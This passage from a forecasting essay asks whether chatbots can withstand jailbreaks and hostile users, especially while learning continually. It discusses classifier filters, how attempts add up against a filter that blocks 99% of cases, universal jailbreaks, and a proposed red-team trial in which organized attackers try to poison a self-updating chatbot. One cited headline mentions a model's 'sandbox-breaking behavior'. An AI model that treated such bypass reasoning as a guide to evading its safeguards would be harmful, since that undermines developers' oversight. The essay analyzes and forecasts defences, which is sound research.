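Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says they would still block some harmless requests out of caution, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. In early testing of Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about another 55%, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the developers reduced blocks without reducing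 safety, whereas loosening the same filter's threshold would have sacrificed some safety.

A blocked user of Fable gets an answer from an older Claude model instead of a flat refusal. A student who asks about protein may not mind. Scripted bots were much more annoying because they changed the subject when they couldn't answer.

### Questions that are easy for people

A chatbot can also fail when nobody is attacking it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

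The Google researchers started from mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. The questions come in families of four close variants, and to pass a family, a model has to get the variants right consistently over repeated tries.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 86% of the families on average, with a range of 81% to 92%. Each model could solve every family at least some of the time, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

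The errors clustered on certain questions. If a model were right 97% of the time, its errors were independent, and it answered each of the four variants twice, it would get all eight answers right 78% of the time (0.97⁸), and more repeats would lower the figure further. A score of 86% is therefore too high for independent errors. Clustering makes a weakness easier for developers to find and fix, but it also helps trolls, because a question that fails once will probably fail again when they show it to their friends.

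Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A text-only chatbot avoids most of these mistakes. The exam also overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because at least one model had already got each seed question wrong. But it consists of single questions with definite answers, so it doesn't test ambiguous questions like the one about the mayor's convictions, or misunderstandings that only come to light ten messages later.

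Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant gains on the exam within six months and invites the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. This repeats the build-break-fix loop with volunteers who don't insult the model.

### One reply in a million

A chatbot that fails once in a million replies would fail a thousand times a day if it sent a billion replies daily. A user who gets 20 of those replies a day would see a failure about once every 137 years.

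False alarms grow in the same way. At a billion exchanges a day, a filter that blocks 0.05% of them blocks 500,000. Most of those are probably harmless, because very few people ask a chatbot how to make nerve gas.

It is also hard to show that a failure rate is as low as one in a million. If a tester checks *n* randomly chosen replies and finds no failures, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore requires three million replies with no failures. A person who checks 480 a day would need 6,250 working days. Software can check replies much faster, but its own error rate must be well below one in a million, or its mistakes will make the result unreliable.

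An average rate describes ordinary users, not attackers, who choose their words to cause a failure. The last filter in Anthropic's trial had one serious break in 198,000 attempts, and a program trying once a second would reach that number in 55 hours. The operator would probably notice and close the account long before then, so part of a chatbot's robustness comes from monitoring its users.

### Like spam, or like software

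The record since 2019 supports the optimistic view that each round of attack and repair leaves fewer weaknesses and makes the next one harder to find. It also gives reason for pessimism, because skilled attackers have found some weakness in every published defense they attacked for long enough.

For decades, software has become safer while methods of finding its bugs have improved. The Firefox browser is a recent example of both. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who has used successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox, as saying that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

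AI companies have started to copy practices from software security. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, looks at how to adapt the practice of reporting flaws privately so that the maker can fix them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale rates how much an attack adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. The draft deals with cyberattacks, and a bot that swears at a customer would score very low on it.

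A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, after which the same trick stops working, but a language model has no such lines to change. In 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of each other, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred of them attract attention, but this kind of fix only makes an attack harder.

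Spam filtering is the closer comparison for a chatbot that has to deal with trolls. Early filters looked for particular words, so spammers misspelled them. Later filters learned from the messages that people marked as spam, and spammers changed their methods again. Neither side has won, but email remains usable because filters catch most spam. They still miss some and occasionally block a legitimate message, but people tolerate this because one unwanted message does little harm.

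An insult that a user gets by jailbreaking a chatbot in a private chat does little harm either. If the standard is whether a chatbot can stay in service, the optimistic view is close enough to the truth for open conversation. It is less reassuring about weapons, where a single successful jailbreak could be disastrous, and companies have put their strongest filters there.

The spam comparison also implies that the work never ends, because a filter trained on this year's attacks will do worse against next year's. People have to keep collecting new attacks and retraining the filter. An operator that runs the chatbot on its own computers can update the filter for every user overnight. If the operator has released the weights for download, people can run the model without the filter, and the operator can't repair the copies they already have.

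## What forecasters have said and what should change an estimate

People have made dated predictions about conversing machines since 1950, and enough of the dates have passed to score some of them.

### Machines that pass for people

Alan Turing predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that in about fifty years a machine would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, questioners correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time when it was given a persona and 64% when it wasn't. Both figures are below 70%, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. His threshold was also rather low, since ELIZA missed it by only seven points.

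Turing also suggested building a machine that would learn as a child does, from a teacher's rewards and punishments. He joked that it couldn't go to school because the other children would make too much fun of it. He didn't predict when such a machine would exist. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test without learning anything lasting from the people who questioned it.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules of his bet with Mitchell Kapor, who doubts that a computer will pass by 2029. Each judge interviews every candidate for two hours, which leaves far more time for awkward questions than a short test would. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave the computer an 85% chance in October 2025. In July 2025, people betting play money on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029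 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. Metaculus (2022) also has a question on when an AI will first pass a long test whose judges are well informed and trying to expose it. The estimate in October 2025 was May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033.

These forecasts bear mainly on the loose reading, because a frozen model could pass all three tests.

### Jailbreaks, solved by 2024

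Forecasts about manipulation are scarcer. In 2024 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. A new method called short-circuiting, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts a harmful answer, had persuaded him to say so publicly. Traders on Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* put the chance at 4% that December. They were right to doubt it, since the AI Security Institute was still producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems in 2026.

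Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* sets a more modest standard, which is that a leading model anyone can download must withstand attack about as well as ordinary software such as Chrome. In September 2025 traders gave such a model a 22% chance of arriving by January 2026, 51% by January 2027, 57% by 2028 and 76% by 2029. No such model had appeared by January 2026.

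The later figures deserve little weight because only seven people had traded. Together, they imply a 37% chance of success during 2026, then 12% during 2027 and 44% during 2028, each assuming no earlier success. There is no obvious reason for the chance to be so low in 2027.

### Continual learning, solved by 2026

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it already knows. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, considered the lack of this ability a huge problem. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes. He saw no obvious way to build this ability into current models, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

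In one reply, an *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would soon be speeding up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes developers retraining models every week, then every day, on experience from real jobs. The AI Futures Project commented that continual learning arrives in the scenario in early 2027.

In another reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own success, but he expected them to improve gradually at both. Kongsilp's shopping models got worse when they judged their own work, which suggests that the second weakness is serious.

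Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel (2025) was still doubtful in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that training models on one checkable skill after another, as the labs do, would make little sense if they were close to building a model that learns like a person.

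As of early December 2026, no widely used general chatbot fits Douglas's prediction. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni describe deployed models as "largely static". Their method, which is still at the research stage, gives a model two phases, wake and sleep. In the wake phase, the model holds new information in short-term memory. In the sleep phase, it takes no input while the system moves that information into fresh weights, to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and then trains the model on examples it has generated. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a model trained this way learned new languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones.

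Anthropic has worked on correcting a model's notes instead of changing its weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Claude reviews its written notes between sessions, a process the researchers call dreaming. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so it fell off the same ledge three times. When the researchers ran the process, Claude compared its notes with the session log, corrected the mistake and reached the next city in under 2,000 steps.

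This could also help a chatbot, but only where the log contains the truth. If a user lied about the mayor, the log shows only that the user made the claim.

Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues could be a turning point, because their model adjusts its own weights after training. But the test he describes is narrow, since the researchers damaged a model and had it repair the fault. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, continual learning in products still consists of software that feeds stored text to the model, sometimes badly. For example, Claude's memory might lead it to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

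Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong, though it has a few weeks left. He didn't define "satisfying", so someone who counts good notes as satisfying could call the prediction half right. Cursor's Composer does keep learning from its users, but it writes code rather than holding conversations.

In October 2025, Manifold traders put only a 40% chance on a yes to *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* Under its rules, better learning within a conversation would count, even with no lasting change to the model. Another Manifold question, about 2026, is closer to what Douglas seems to have meant, because it requires a model to remember facts or skills over a long period as a person does.

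### Almost everyone expected too little

One missed deadline is weak evidence about the next few decades, particularly as recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

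The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. His own estimate had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

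Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If Douglas was speaking about a year ahead, the same rule would put a solution between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

The State of AI Report, which makes specific predictions each year and grades them the next, has a more mixed record. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. So even if forecasters underestimate AI in general, a third of specific predictions about the next year can still fail.

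### Opponents also improve

Todd's results are mostly about capabilities, and there is a good reason not to extend them to security: a mathematics problem stays the same as models improve, but a troll who fails tries something else, and can use a better model to find it. Suppose a new defence doubles the work needed for a successful attack, while cheaper AI halves the cost of each unit of work. A successful attack then costs the same as before, although both sides have better technology.

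The two predictions from 2024 were wrong in opposite directions. Researchers expected AI to need about 30 years for a famous mathematics problem, but it seems to have needed less than two. Dalrymple expected jailbreaks to be solved within months, but they remain unsolved two years later. Two cases don't establish a rule, but we would expect these results if attackers keep up with defenders.

*State of Jailbreaks* attributes improvements in security to investment in safeguards, so a forecaster learns more from what companies spend on safeguards than from models' math scores.

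### What "within decades" does to a small chance

If an event has a constant chance *h* of happening each year, its chance of happening within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

A constant 1% chance each year gives about a 26% chance over 30 years, and a constant 3% chance gives about 60%. Two people who both think the event very unlikely next year can therefore disagree substantially about the next 30 years.

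The yearly chance won't stay constant. If AI speeds up research, most of the chance may fall in the next ten years, and if the problem has no solution, the chance is zero every year. The second possibility lowers the long-run estimate even when the average yearly chance stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0% or 6%. The average is 3%, but the chance over 30 years is half of 84%, or 42%, instead of the 60% that a constant 3% would give. Each year without success should also make the forecaster think zero more likely.

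### Could be built, will be deployed

A system that would satisfy the strict reading might be possible and still never reach the public. The forecast needs both, so

P(yes) = P(someone could build it) × P(someone deploys it, given that they could).

Multiplying invented figures of 60% and 25% gives 15%. Someone impressed by research progress may be thinking only of the 60%.

The Kurzweil bet also depends on what developers choose to do, not only on what the technology can do. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, one commenter argued that Kurzweil should lose even if the technology is good enough, because nobody would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. The jailbreak market's creator similarly doubted that companies would adopt a solution immediately, because jailbreaks did little damage and users disliked heavy restrictions.

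The main reason to expect labs to deploy live learning is that models now learn nothing from so much useful experience. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users and does nothing to improve the model. But he also says that if a model could hold six months of work in context at once, in-context learning might be good enough without any change to the weights.

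Companies also have an incentive to keep human approval, as explained in the case for supervision. *What happens after we solve continual learning? (2025)* points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single version that doesn't change. A company that solved the learning problem would still need new ways to check a model that keeps changing.

### Observations that should move an estimate

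In the table, a strong observation multiplies or divides the odds by about ten, a moderate one by about three, and a weak one by less than two. These factors are rough judgments.

| Observation | Direction | Strength | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open chatbot learns in public for a year, with unreviewed updates and an open invitation to attack it, and suffers no lasting damage | Up | Strong or more | Strict |
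| Hostile users repeatedly corrupt chatbots that score users' reliability and limit each user's influence | Down | Moderate | Strict; weak for middle |
| Someone proves, under realistic assumptions, that a learner cannot resist a large hostile group without trusted human judgments | Down | Strong | Strict |
| A leading developer drops its filters and harmful incidents don't increase | Up | Moderate | Strict |
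| A general chatbot trained on users' conversations clearly outperforms a twin trained without them | Up | Strong | Middle; weak for strict |
| The cost of breaking the best models keeps rising under updated attacks | Up | Weak | Loose |
| Another year passes without anyone trying unreviewed learning in open conversation | Down | Weak | Strict |

A proof should change an estimate only as far as its assumptions hold. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that when reliable raters are a minority, ratings alone can't identify them, but this leaves open whether a chatbot could use other evidence, such as what it already knows or reads elsewhere. If the standard for robustness is staying in service, a proof that every model has some prompt that defeats it should hardly change the estimate.

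A developer dropping its filters should raise the estimate only if it doesn't replace them with something equivalent, such as a longer list of forbidden topics in the system prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the filters had covered insults and false accusations as well as weapons, because a chatbot for open conversation receives insults and false accusations every day.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* offers a usable measure of a model's resistance to manipulation, the cost of reliably breaking it. A rise in that cost would be weak evidence of progress if testers used the same attacks each year, so they need to keep adding new ones.

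### A test of the strict reading

A convincing test would have to run long enough for small errors to build up and for attackers to learn from their failures.

- The chatbot talks with at least 100,000 people about anything for 12 months. It updates itself at least once a day, and nobody reviews the updates. It has no scripted replies, filters or written principles.
- Hostile users make up 30% of active accounts, about the share of BlenderBot 3's users who provoked it or sent toxic messages. They include an organized group of 1,000 people, who earn bounties and can check what the chatbot has learned before trying again.
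- Attackers register each lie or bad habit with a referee before they try to teach it. The referee then tests for it from new accounts. At most 1% of these targets may still affect strangers a week after the attack.
- Experienced customer-service staff handle the same mix of users by text. Judges who don't know which replies are the chatbot's examine 10,000 conversations from each side, in both the first and last months. The chatbot's rate of serious failures may exceed the staff's by at most 0.3 percentage points.
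- At the end, the chatbot must do better in ordinary conversation than a frozen copy from the first day. Otherwise it could pass by ignoring everyone.

The margin is 0.3 points because, if both sides really failed in 1% of conversations, chance would usually make samples of this size differ by less than that. The referee is there because a narrow lie is almost impossible to find if you don't know what to look for.

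If a system passed, the optimists would be right on the strict reading of the question. A single failure would leave the question open, because a better system might pass a year later, but repeated failures by well-funded teams would be strong evidence against the optimists.

### A worked update

The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a forecaster gives the strict reading a 10% chance of coming true within 30 years. Then a developer runs a shorter version of the test, lasting six months, and the chatbot passes. The forecaster thinks such a result had a 40% chance if the strict reading will come true and a 5% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

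(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.040 / 0.085 ≈ 47%.

If the chatbot had failed, the same assumptions would give

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.915 ≈ 7%.

A failure moves the estimate much less because the forecaster expected one either way.

A published pass is also weaker evidence if several companies run such trials privately and publish only the successes, because a pass is then more likely to be published even if the strict reading is false. Raising the chance of such a false pass from 5% to 20% reduces the first answer from 47% to 18%. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a trial that the developer announced before it began.
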